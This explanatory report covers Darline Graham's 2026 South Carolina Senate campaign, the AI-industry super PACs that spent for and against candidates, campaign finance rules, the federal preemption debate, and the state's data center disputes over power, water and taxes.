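# Darline Graham's 2026 South Carolina Senate campaign and AI industry backing

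## AI industry super PACs before the South Carolina race

Darline Graham, a Republican, was appointed to the US Senate from South Carolina in July 2026 after her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died. In November she lost the election for a full term to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Two super PACs tied to the AI industry had spent $4.8 million to help Graham. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) described this as the industry's largest bet on a competitive general election race. The money came from a network that AI executives and investors had set up a year earlier to shape how Congress regulates their business.

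### What a super PAC may do

A political action committee, or PAC, raises money and spends it on elections. Ordinary PACs face limits on how much they can accept and how much they can give to candidates. A super PAC can accept unlimited contributions, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns (SiliconANGLE, *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC*, 2025). Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the government could not stop corporations from spending independently on elections, and an appeals court then struck down the limits on contributions to groups that only spend independently.

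Super PACs spend mostly on independent expenditures, which are ads, mailers and text messages that urge a vote for or against a named candidate and are made without the candidate's involvement. Under the rules in *Independent expenditures*, published by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency in charge of federal campaign finance law, a committee that has spent $10,000 or more on a contest must report within 48 hours of an ad's appearance. After the 20th day before the vote, which was October 14 for the election of November 3, 2026, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. An ad for one candidate and an ad against the opponent count toward the same total, but a primary and a general election count separately.

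Donors' names come out more slowly, in the committee's regular reports, so the public can learn of an ad within days but wait months to find out who paid for it. Nonprofit advocacy groups do not have to disclose their donors, so the public may never learn who funded their ads. These groups can run "issue ads" that praise or attack a candidate by name. If the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group has to submit only an annual tax filing with its total receipts, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet.

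Super PACs may not make contributions, so they may not run ads in coordination with a candidate. Money spent "in cooperation, consultation, or concert" with a candidate, or at the candidate's suggestion, counts as a contribution under the statute that the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) quoted in a lawsuit against the FEC. But the FEC treats an ad as coordinated only if it meets all three parts of a test, which cover who paid for the ad, what it contains, and how the spender and the campaign dealt with each other. A television spot that a campaign manager phones a super PAC to order would likely count as coordinated, while one that takes its themes from the candidate's public website generally would not.

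The agency has made further exceptions. Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) lists one decision that lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing and another that lets them work together on text messages asking for donations. The group went to court over the canvassing decision in May 2026. Never Back Down, the nominally independent super PAC behind Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential bid, paid for his air travel and ran his ground organizing in early primary states such as Iowa.

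### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest of the AI networks, started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. In its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group described its mission as keeping the United States the global leader in AI and serving as the industry's "political and policy center of gravity". Political strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto lead it.

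The AI industry's super PACs took their design from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake attacked candidates who wanted regulation its donors disliked and helped friendly candidates in both parties. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Fairshake put $200 million into those elections, and a major bill on stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency) later became law.

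Leading the Future mostly raises money and passes it on to American Mission, which spends it on Republicans, and Think Big, which spends it on Democrats. This lets the same donors court both parties. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs issue ads and does not have to name its donors, as Axios noted in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Late in the 2026 campaign, the network added Building the Future to support candidates who favor data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

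Four people gave $75 million of the $75.1 million that the lead committee raised, and the AI search company Perplexity gave the other $100,000. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. These dates and amounts come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of Tech Influence Watch, Molly White's tracker of election spending by AI and crypto groups. The tracker also lists $50 million under Andreessen Horowitz, but that sum matches the two founders' gifts and doesn't look like additional money.

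The network itself has announced much higher figures of $125 million for the second half of 2025 and more than $140 million by the time of its first filing of 2026. These include affiliated groups, such as the nonprofit, so outsiders can check only part of them. There has been no gift on the scale of the founders' since February 2026. By the start of October, Brockman had told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

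OpenAI says the Brockmans gave as private citizens. In its June 2026 post *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, the company wrote that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has any view into its operations. OpenAI employees had been pressing executives about the connection for weeks before the post, one employee told Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

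American Mission, the committee that matters most for South Carolina, raised almost no money on its own. Its only sizable outside gift was $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale's company. The rest came from the lead committee in three transfers. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* dates the first two, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported the third, which equaled the first two combined.

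| Period | Transfer to American Mission | Leading the Future's cash at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | $5 million (December 15) | $39.3 million |
| January to March 2026 | $5 million (February 24) | $51.1 million |
| April to June 2026 | $10 million | $31.5 million |

Think Big received the same amounts in the same periods, so by midyear Leading the Future had split $40 million evenly between the parties.

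American Mission's early spending in Texas concentrated on open seats in the March 2026 Republican primaries. The Texas Tribune found that most ads from AI super PACs there never mentioned AI. A spot for the lawyer Chris Gober called him a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" and came closest to mentioning AI in a line about investing in technology to defeat China. American Mission spent about $747,000 on Gober through late February and accounted for nearly half of all advertising on his behalf. Polls at the time showed that most voters were skeptical of AI and opposed data centers near their homes, which is probably why the ads focused on other subjects.

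### The quarrel over federal preemption

The donors want Congress to pass a national AI law that would override state AI laws, an approach called federal preemption. Congress has not passed a general AI law, and states have begun to write their own. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

Leading the Future argues that different AI rules in every state would slow American companies and let China catch up. KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reported that one of the group's early ads warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Vlasto told CNBC that the group wants a consistent national framework and does not oppose state laws as such. It supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul had lawmakers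 soften the reporting duties and penalties. NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws.

Which description fits depends on what the national law would contain, which is still unsettled. Two attempts to limit state AI laws failed in Congress in 2025, including a provision that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wanted in a budget bill. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a framework urging Congress to override state laws it considers unduly burdensome. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be the foundation of whatever Republicans do. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, answered that both parties dislike "preempting with nothing".

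Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, launched the Public First network in late 2025 as a counterweight to Leading the Future. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, backs three super PACs: Defending Our Values for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and a bipartisan one under the Public First name. The network wants AI companies to disclose more about their models, tighter export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes preemption of state AI laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards first. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be a natural part of the constitutional order if a comprehensive federal law were in place.

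Public First offers political protection to officials who support AI regulation. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quotes a release in which Carson said, "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." Stewart's pitch to conservatives stressed children, workers and keeping advanced technology from China. Despite their feud, the two networks both promise to beat China and favor some protection for children online.

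Public First's funding is harder to trace than its rival's. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither may go toward electing anyone. Yet Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy between April and June. Under Anthropic's terms, that money must have come from other donors, whom the nonprofit does not publicly name. Carson has said that they include employees of OpenAI and Google. Some critics doubt that Anthropic's motives are public-spirited. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) answered that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

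### The record by July 2026

The networks fought each other directly in one race, the June 23 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers much of Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for the open seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. KERA News gives a total of $23 million for the two networks, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) also counts other groups that favored AI safety rules. Those groups probably include crypto billionaire Chris Larsen's super PAC, which spent $3.3 million for Bores and would explain most of the difference.

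Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI law, supported a temporary halt on new data centers, and said on election night that he would take no cues from either company. He had been the favorite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Leading the Future defeated its target, but the result is hard to call a win for its policy, because the likely next congressman holds much the same views. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors AI safety rules, said Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. That may be too generous to Bores's side, since $15 million or more went into promoting him.

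In other races, both networks had mostly backed winners. CNBC counted 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future as of July 9. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet had one, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois, had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

These figures are weak evidence of the money's effect, because the networks chose whom to count. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, and incumbents usually win. A group that picked 26 candidates, each with a hypothetical 95 percent chance of winning, could expect about 25 victories without spending anything. Leading the Future has won 25 of the primaries already decided. American Mission sometimes waited for a favorite to emerge. In the Lubbock area of Texas, it stayed out of the first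 round, in which the businessman Tom Sell took 40 percent, more than double any rival's share. It then spent about $579,000 on him in the opening weeks of the runoff, the second vote held when nobody wins a majority.

Counted by dollars instead of candidates, the two networks' primary spending went mostly to races in real doubt, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). But $21.3 million of the $50.7 million total was spent for or against Bores alone. The money is more likely to have swung Gober's open primary, since American Mission paid for so much of his advertising, though nobody can say how he would have done without it.

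Molly White told NPR, in the report that KERA News carried, that the winning side would present its results as "sort of a threat" to other candidates. Kovacevich likewise thought the spending was partly a signal to politicians. A long list of winners can serve that purpose even if their seats were safe and the network did nothing to cause their victories. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in the bank at the start of July, the month Lindsey Graham's death opened the South Carolina seat.

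## How Graham became senator and won the nomination, July to August 2026

Lindsey Graham died suddenly in Washington on July 11, 2026, at 71, from a tear in his aorta. A month earlier he had won the Republican primary for a fifth term. His death left open his Senate seat until January 3, 2027, and the Republican line on the November ballot. The governor could fill the seat alone, but Republican voters had to choose the new nominee and would vote within a month.

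### The appointment

On July 13 President Donald Trump recommended Lindsey Graham's younger sister, Darline, for the seat. He wrote in a post that naming her would be "a fabulous tribute to Lindsey" (Michigan Public, *South Carolina's governor names Lindsey Graham's sister to serve out his term*, 2026). Governor Henry McMaster appointed her the same day, and Tim Scott, the state's other senator, supported the choice. She took the oath on July 14 and became the first woman to represent South Carolina in the Senate.

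Graham was 62 and had never run for office. Since 2019 she had led the state Commission for the Blind, which helps people with little or no sight find work and live independently. She later said the commission had 130 employees and a $90 million budget. Before that she worked for Clemson University and two state agencies, according to *Gov. McMaster Appoints Darline Graham to the U.S. Senate* (South Carolina Governor's Office, 2026). Some coverage uses her husband's surname, Nordone.

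Voters who knew of her mostly knew her from her brother's life story. They grew up in one room behind their parents' bar and liquor store in the small town of Central. Their parents died just over a year apart, when Darline was 13 and Lindsey was in college. He became her guardian and later adopted her. She appeared in his ads and stood beside him at rallies.

McMaster apparently expected her to serve out the term and leave. Someone familiar with his thinking told the Associated Press that he had never contemplated her running for the seat (Kinnard, 2026, *South Carolina Republicans line up to run in special primary*). Republican senators had heard that she was not interested in a full term, according to Jewish Insider's *Darline Graham’s foreign policy flub rattles GOP ahead of S.C. Senate runoff* (2026). Graham said she had not planned to run when she accepted the appointment, and that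 Trump talked her into it in the Oval Office during her first week as senator. Several of her brother's campaign consultants also urged her to run.

Trump had earlier suggested that he might back Russell Fry, a congressman from the Myrtle Beach area, but he changed course after meeting Graham. On July 17 he announced in a post, reproduced by Axios (2026), that he had asked her to run and that she would have his "Complete and Total Endorsement" if she did. She told the Fox News host Sean Hannity "I'm in" on July 20, the day before candidates could start filing. Graham had been a caretaker senator, and her entry gave one candidate the advantage of incumbency in the state's first open Senate race in 22 years.

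### The special primary of August 11

Because Lindsey Graham had already won the nomination, state law let the party hold a new primary to replace him. Filing ran from July 21 to July 28, the day of his funeral service in Washington. The vote took place two weeks later. People who had voted in the June Democratic primary could not take part.

Ten Republicans were on the ballot. Ralph Norman, a 73-year-old real estate developer from Rock Hill, had served in Congress since 2017 and was vice chair of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives. He had just finished third in the primary for governor. Fry was in his second term in the House. Mark Sanford, a former governor and congressman whose rise had stalled after a 2009 affair, again campaigned on the national debt. Mark Lynch, a businessman from Greenville, had lost to Lindsey Graham in June.

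Darline Graham kept her brother's experienced staff but could not take over his campaign account. Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, explained in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sen. Darline Graham will seek full term to her late brother’s seat* (2026) that federal rules allowed her brother's campaign to transfer only $2,000 to hers. By August 5 she had raised about $347,000, compared with Norman's $935,000.

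Many Republicans doubted that the president's support would be enough. Operatives interviewed for Axios' *Republicans skeptical Darline Graham can win a full Senate term* (2026) said her surname had drawbacks. Conservatives had never fully trusted Lindsey Graham, who had made deals with Democrats and once criticized Trump, and he had won less than 60 percent of the June primary vote against little-known opponents. Voters also did not know what his sister believed. South Carolinians had resisted chosen successors before. They rejected appointed senators who sought full terms in 1954 and 1966, and in June 2026 Lieutenant Governor Pamela Evette lost the primary for governor despite endorsements from both Trump and McMaster.

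Graham spent much of the short campaign in Washington. She gave her first stump speech on August 1, ten days before the vote, telling several hundred Republicans in Lexington that she had never wanted to be a politician and was "answering President Trump's call to serve" (Kinnard, 2026, *Darline Graham promotes Trump's agenda in her political debut*). She took part in a televised debate on August 3 but skipped the debate the next evening. Her spokeswoman told FITSNews (2026), a South Carolina political site, that the second debate clashed with the Senate schedule.

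On August 11 Graham, the sitting senator with the president's endorsement, came first with 32.8 percent. Norman took 24.6 percent, Fry 19.7 percent and Sanford 14.9 percent. South Carolina requires a majority, so Graham and Norman went on to a runoff on August 25. Adcox (2026) reported in *Graham, Norman advance to runoff in special GOP Senate primary* that Norman led in ten counties of the Upstate, the state's conservative northwest, Fry led in his own district around Myrtle Beach, and Graham led everywhere else.

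### Norman's case and Graham's

Norman ran on his voting record. "You know how I'm going to vote," he told audiences, citing his ratings from conservative groups such as the Club for Growth. He argued that voters should not have to guess about a senator, as they would with Graham. He also cast her as the choice of the Washington establishment. This was odd coming from a five-term congressman, but it had some basis, since the president, the governor and the Senate majority leader all eventually backed her.

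Norman also had to explain his differences with Trump. He had supported former governor Nikki Haley for president in 2024, and in Congress he had at first refused to vote for Trump's main tax and spending bill. He said he had broken with the president only because the spending was too high. Some voters liked that he had disagreed with Trump. David Casey, a financial advisor in Rock Hill, told News From The States that he worried Graham would be a "yes" person to the administration (*Darline Graham wins GOP nomination for next US Senate term*, 2026).

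Graham presented her political inexperience as a strength. When critics said she wasn't a politician, she usually replied "guilty as charged". She pointed to her decades in state government and said Norman had run for office 14 times, "always chasing the next office". In her closing statement at the runoff debate, she said the only accomplishment she could find from his time in Congress was naming a post office. She claimed to have done more in 20 days, citing a Russia sanctions bill named for her brother and her co-sponsorship of the SAVE America Act, a voting bill that Trump wanted. Her brother had pushed for the sanctions for years, so her part in passing them was probably modest.

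She also promised to keep bringing federal money home. She told supporters in Aiken that if South Carolina didn't get the resources, they would go somewhere else, according to Michigan Public's *Sen. Darline Graham wins GOP nomination for U.S. Senate in South Carolina* (2026). Norman, who wanted deep spending cuts, was unlikely to make that promise. The Washington Examiner's analysis *What Darline Graham’s win means for the GOP* suggests that the promise mattered in rural areas, where people remembered Lindsey Graham's help in getting things like fire trucks.

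### The August 18 debate

The two candidates met once before the runoff, at the Newberry Opera House on August 18. A moderator asked Graham whether Taiwan and the South China Sea were national security issues for the United States and, if so, why. She asked to hear the question again, then said she was "not that informed on national security". After mentioning her brother's 33 years in the Air Force, she added, "National security is not my thing, not my area of expertise," and some in the audience booed.

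Administrations of both parties have long held that the United States has a security interest in Taiwan, so the question was easy. It also fell within her brother's specialty. Kinnard and Junkroski (2026) noted in *Sen. Darline Graham avoids giving direct answer to national security question* that he had led a delegation to Taiwan in 2022. Norman called Taiwan an ally and mentioned its computer chips. He said afterward that a six-year Senate term was no place for on-the-job training.

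Norman also had trouble with foreign policy that night. Asked what victory in the war with Iran would look like, he said the president should end the war but would have to tell Americans what that would take, according to the transcript in SCETV's *Special US Senate Runoff Debate Recap* (2026). Asked the same question, Graham said several times that she trusted Trump. Her answers were consistent but gave little sense of what she would do if she disagreed with him.

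After the debate, reporters gave her another chance to answer the Taiwan question. She replied that South Carolinians worried more about their pocketbooks than about the South China Sea, and that she had repeatedly called China a threat during the debate. Some voters agreed with her priorities, but others didn't. Matthew Gusmer, a York County farmer who had been wavering, decided on Norman after hearing her answer. He said foreign policy affected what he paid for fuel and fertilizer.

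The debate confirmed Republican professionals' earlier concerns. Several people, including two senators, had warned Graham that she faced a hard fight, and Republicans had privately worried about sending a grieving sister out to campaign without a platform. A senior campaign official involved in the race told Jewish Insider that she could have won before the debate but was now "done for". Another source blamed the people around Lindsey Graham who had encouraged her to run.

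### How she won the runoff

Trump put more effort into the runoff than he had into most primaries that year. He called South Carolina officials to line up support, and Fry endorsed Graham on August 14. A week later Trump held a rally for her in Myrtle Beach and told the crowd to pretend his own name was on the ballot. McMaster, who had stayed out of the first round, endorsed her that day. Outside groups, including Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., spent heavily for her. On the eve of the vote, Trump told supporters by phone that he had gotten her into the race and had to make sure she won.

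Graham won 52.4 percent to 47.6 percent, a margin of 18,074 votes. The result surprised many people in both camps. According to *S.C. Succession* (Folks, 2026), one late public poll had shown a tie, most internal polls had Norman ahead, and Norman told his supporters that he hadn't prepared a concession speech.

| | August 11 votes | August 25 votes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham | 109,881 | 193,486 | +83,605 |
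| Ralph Norman | 82,627 | 175,412 | +92,785 |
| Eight other candidates | 143,047 | – | – |
| Total | 335,555 | 368,898 | +33,343 |

Norman gained more votes between the rounds than Graham did, but not enough to overcome her first-round lead. He took about 53 percent of the votes that became available when the other candidates dropped out and turnout rose, and he needed about 58 percent.

Many of them lived in Fry's district. News From The States' *A by-the-numbers look at Darline Graham's runoff win* (2026) found that Graham won all eight counties Fry had carried there on August 11. In Horry County, home of Myrtle Beach, she took 73 percent and led by roughly 17,000 votes, which canceled out Norman's lead in Greenville County, the state's largest. Trump's rally and Fry's endorsement reached the same voters, so the county results can't show which mattered more.

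McMaster had argued that Graham was the stronger candidate for November. The runoff was a poor test of that because only about 12 percent of registered voters took part. Nearly half of them voted for Norman even though the president campaigned against him. Some of Norman's voters had specific objections to Graham that a Democrat could also use. Mike Sellers of Rock Hill said her level of experience "wasn't really cutting it" for him (Kinnard and Collins, 2026, *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP nomination to replace her late brother*). Norman later endorsed her for the general election.

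### Annie Andrews and the November ballot

The Democrats had nominated Annie Andrews in June. Andrews, a pediatrician in her mid-forties, grew up in Indianapolis and moved to the Charleston area in 2009. She worked for 14 years at the children's hospital of the Medical University of South Carolina. The 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, drew her into gun safety activism, and she later researched how to prevent firearm injuries in children. In 2022 she ran for the US House in the coastal 1st district and lost to the Republican Nancy Mace by 14 points. She then founded a political group focused on issues affecting children, such as gun violence, poverty and climate change.

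Andrews entered the Senate race in May 2025, saying Trump's choice of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary had persuaded her to run. In her launch message, she accused Lindsey Graham of changing his positions to stay in office and of doing little for South Carolinians in 22 years (Kinnard, 2025, *Meet Dr. Annie Andrews*). She attacked his votes for Trump's cabinet and his ties to Elon Musk, whom she accused of taking a chainsaw to Social Security, Medicare and veterans' health care. On June 9, 2026, she won the Democratic primary with 61.5 percent, against 30.2 percent for Brandon Brown, a former college administrator.

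A month later, the senator Andrews had built her campaign around died. Kinnard's (2026) *Darline Graham, Ralph Norman go head-to-head in South Carolina's GOP Senate runoff* reports that she shifted to a broader critique of the Republicans who wanted to succeed him. The delay gave her some advantages. She had already raised more than $10 million and had no primary left to fight, while Graham and Norman spent August attacking each other. Still, South Carolina had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998, and Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* called Graham heavily favored.

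Two minor-party candidates joined them on the ballot: Kasie Whitener, a former chair of the state Libertarian Party's committee, and Mark Hackett of the Constitution Party.

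## What Graham and Andrews proposed on AI and data centers

Graham wanted companies to keep building data centers, while Andrews called for a two-year halt to construction. Neither said much in public about AI itself, so the discussion of AI policy in this race was mostly about data centers.

### Graham's position

At the Republican primary debate on August 3, 20 days after her swearing-in, Graham said "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers." *Data Center Darline* (2026), an attack site from the Annie Andrews campaign, quotes both lines without the surrounding discussion.

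Russell Fry criticized her the next evening at the debate she skipped. He said she wanted "unfettered data centers" in South Carolina "without local control, without local buy-in", according to *Energy politics prominent in big South Carolina Senate primary* (Portuondo, 2026). Fry was trailing and needed an issue, so he may have exaggerated what she said. Neither of her quoted lines addresses who should approve a project.

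By the general election Graham had a fuller position. She opposed moratoriums, said a halt would hand China an advantage, and supported local control over projects. She may have always believed in local control, or may have added it after Fry's attack. Other Republicans took the same position, including Mike Collins of Georgia, who said he favored "local control" when his opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff, attacked him over tax breaks for data centers, according to Roll Call's *Data center anxiety plays out in Senate campaign debates* (2026). Republicans who wanted more data centers had good reason to promise that no town would be forced to accept one, since 50 percent of adults in a Pew survey cited in the same article thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38 percent in January.

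The Senate's main vote on data centers before the election was on September 30, when it considered whether to take up the Ratepayer Protection Act. The bill would make each state consider charging data centers and other very large customers for the grid upgrades they need. States would have a year to start and two years to finish, and could decide against the charges. The vote was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 needed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) names four Democrats who voted yes. The other 53 yes votes match the number of Republicans in the Senate, so Graham must have voted yes too.

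The bill had passed the House 417 to 3, but Senate Democrats objected that it was optional. They preferred a proposal that would direct federal energy regulators to make large customers pay, according to the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026). Republicans answered that theirs was the only bill that could pass before the election. Graham's vote therefore shows that she accepted the principle that data centers should cover their own costs, but not whether she would have forced them to.

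After she lost, the Senate returned to the subject and approved a bill to speed up big energy projects and make data centers pay for the energy they use, the Associated Press' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reported on November 20.

Andrews's campaign also accused Graham of supporting nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centers "as one of her first acts as a Senator". The articles it linked as evidence are about the tax law that Congress passed in 2025, a year before Graham's appointment, so she can't have voted for it.

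### Andrews's position

Andrews said her moratorium was meant to strengthen local governments. She told WSOC-TV that she wanted two years so that communities and local officials could "negotiate with these very wealthy, powerful corporations" (*Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina*, 2026). She also promised, "If a community says no, the answer is no."

These are separate proposals. The moratorium would stop new development everywhere for a fixed time, even in communities that want it. The second promise amounts to a permanent local veto, which would still let willing communities build.

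Andrews's description doesn't make clear whether she meant a national halt or one limited to South Carolina. A US senator could introduce and vote for a national halt in Congress, but could only lobby the state legislature for a statewide one. Her run for the US Senate suggests she meant a national halt, though her phrase "our local communities" could fit either. She also didn't say whether projects that already had permits could go ahead.

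H.5286, a bill published by the South Carolina General Assembly (2026) in February, is an example of what a statewide version could cover. It would have barred the state, counties and cities from giving final approval to new data centers until January 1, 2028. The ban would have applied to rezoning, site plans, building permits, tax deals and other incentives. Officials could still have taken applications and negotiated, which is roughly what Andrews wanted them to do during that time.

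The moratorium was a late addition to her platform. In April 2026 her campaign site listed ten planks, none of them about data centers. One had the title "Protecting Kids, Not Big Tech", as a page from that time, the Annie Andrews campaign's *No More Endless Wars*, shows. The plank's contents are probably four points that appear together in a summary of her platform, GoodParty.org's *Annie Andrews*:

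- protect children from social media addiction and online exploitation, partly by getting phones out of schools
- rein in tech companies that misuse personal data
- establish a national digital bill of rights
- regulate AI and facial recognition tools "that can discriminate or be abused"

Only the last point is about AI. It concerns tools people already use, such as software that police might use to identify a suspect, and doesn't name a law or an agency. Most of the plank is about phones and social media, which fits her background as a pediatrician.

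### What neither candidate addressed

Neither candidate appears to have taken a public position on chip exports, AI's effect on jobs, the risks of more advanced AI, or federal preemption, the issue the AI super PACs cared about most. Andrews's plank on children doesn't mention chatbots, though it would extend naturally to them.

Graham would probably have voted to preempt state AI laws, because she followed Trump on most issues and his White House had asked Congress to override those laws. Her support for local control doesn't suggest otherwise, since it was about where companies build data centers. Andrews wanted more regulation of AI but didn't say whether Congress or the states should write it. Voters who cared mainly about these questions had little information beyond each candidate's party.

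### Data centers in South Carolina

South Carolina has few data centers for the region, but the state Department of Commerce told lawmakers that it doesn't formally track them. WRHI's *SC Senate Committee Advances First Major Data Center Regulation Bill* (2026) estimates 20 to 30, compared with roughly 200 in Georgia and 600 in Virginia. The Washington Examiner's *Nancy Mace calls for data center construction freeze in South Carolina* (2026) cites 44 for South Carolina and 398 for Virginia, so the estimates clearly use different definitions.

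The dispute was about future data centers. Tax incentives, cheap land and growing energy infrastructure attract developers to South Carolina. In July 2026, CNBC ranked it among the ten states best placed to win AI data center deals, according to the Office of Rep. Nancy Mace's *Rep. Nancy Mace Renews Call for One-Year Moratorium* (2026).

The best-known project is in Spartanburg County, in the Upstate. NorthMark Strategies and its subsidiary Valara Holdings are converting a former Kohler kitchen and bath factory into a $2.8 billion computing center, and the plans include a power plant. Blythewood Online's *SC counties are enacting data center moratoriums* (2026) reported in July that hundreds of residents came to a three-hour meeting about the project with state environmental regulators. Residents also went to court, arguing that they were denied a meaningful public review. In late August,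 state regulators ruled that the rules for public power plants did not apply to the project.

When a data center has its own power plant instead of buying electricity from a utility, the utility's customers are less likely to pay for the generators. But the neighbors get a power plant as well as a data center, and the August ruling removed one of the public reviews that might have given them a say.

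Developers have also proposed large centers in different parts of the state. In rural Colleton County, west of Charleston, Eagle Rock Partners wants to build near Green Pond. The plan first came up publicly at a zoning meeting in December 2025, according to *Who will pay to run the Colleton County data center?* (Teague, 2025), a commentary for the League of Women Voters. Farmers there fear for their land and water, while some other residents welcome the investment. In York County, on the North Carolina border, residents complained about the noise, water use and proximity of a QTS development near Rock Hill.

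### Power, water and who pays

State utilities expect data centers to account for 60 to 70 percent of South Carolina's new power demand in the coming years, according to the Tega Cay Sun's *Debate Intensifies Over Proposed “Data Center Development Act” in South Carolina* (2026). State senator Richard Cash said in a 2025 floor debate that an average data center uses as much electricity as 125,000 homes, a figure that appears in the SC Policy Council's *Data centers in South Carolina*. Federal estimates quoted in News From The States' *Data centers gobble up energy* suggest that one megawatt powers 400 to 900 homes, so the data center Cash described would need about 140 to 310 megawatts.

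That is plausible for one of the big new centers but not for the average existing one. Twenty centers of that size would use as much power as 2.5 million homes, and South Carolina has a little over two million households.

Data centers can affect other customers' bills because of how utilities pay for power plants. A utility forecasts demand, gets regulators' approval for a new plant, builds it, and recovers the cost from customers over decades. If the forecast is right, the data centers buy the extra power and help pay off the plant, but if one closes early or never opens, the remaining customers may have to cover the shortfall.

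South Carolina has had a similar experience. In 2017, utilities abandoned two unfinished reactors at the V.C. Summer nuclear plant after spending about $9 billion, and customers are still paying for the reactors.

A critic of the forecasts told Charleston City Paper (*data center regs get bipartisan traction*, 2026) that the expected growth was "highly speculative" because the utilities had little experience estimating demand from data centers. He wanted every utility to require long-term contracts that cover the cost of new generation, as the state-owned power company Santee Cooper does. He also wanted binding financial guarantees, because a contract offers little protection if the company that signed it goes bankrupt in the second year.

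The risk may be smaller. The SC Policy Council, which is otherwise wary of data centers, expects population growth over 40 years to create new customers for any power they leave behind, though that growth could take many years to use up the spare power. The Palmetto Promise Institute's *The Energy Equation* argues that tech companies have enough capital to pay for new plants themselves, but a company that can afford to pay won't necessarily do so unless a contract or a law requires it.

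The evidence on water is thinner. *South Carolina Should Welcome Data Centers*, from the regional development group SouthernCarolina Alliance, states that modern centers mostly recirculate cooling water in a sealed loop and draw none from rivers or aquifers after the first fill. This is true of some designs, but they often need more electricity than systems that cool by evaporation. Many power plants also use water, so a center's total water use depends partly on where its power comes from.

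### The tax terms

South Carolina exempts some data center purchases from sales tax. Counties can also offer a "fee in lieu of taxes", a negotiated payment that replaces ordinary property tax. A bill in the 2026 session, H.4583, would have revoked all tax incentives and exemptions for data centers, according to S&P Global (2026).

A figure of $828 million for the sales tax lost to these breaks came up on the state Senate floor. The correct figure was $828,288, about a thousandth of that, according to a correction to the SC Policy Council's *S.C. Senate waters down data center reform* (2026).

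However, the $828,288 in forgone sales tax is a poor guide to future losses. At the state's 6 percent rate, it corresponds to less than $14 million of purchases, and a developer could spend far more than that on computers for a single project the size of Spartanburg's. If a developer bought $1 billion of exempt equipment, the state would give up $60 million. The figure also leaves out property tax deals, which can matter more to a county than sales tax does.

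### What the state and the counties had done by autumn 2026

The legislature's main attempt to regulate data centers was S.867, the Data Center Development Act, introduced on January 29, 2026. According to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an advocacy group that called such rules onerous, the bill would have created a data center office in the state Department of Environmental Services, required permits, and made operators report their energy and water use every year. State regulators would also have reviewed the utility costs tied to each project, as AARP's *What South Carolina’s Data Center Bill Could Mean for Utility Customers* (2026) explains.

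Although the SouthernCarolina Alliance wants more data centers, it called the bill's approach common sense. The SC Policy Council complained that senators had watered the bill down. A committee sent it to the full Senate on April 28, but the session was due to end on May 14. In July, South Carolina still had no statewide rules for data centers.

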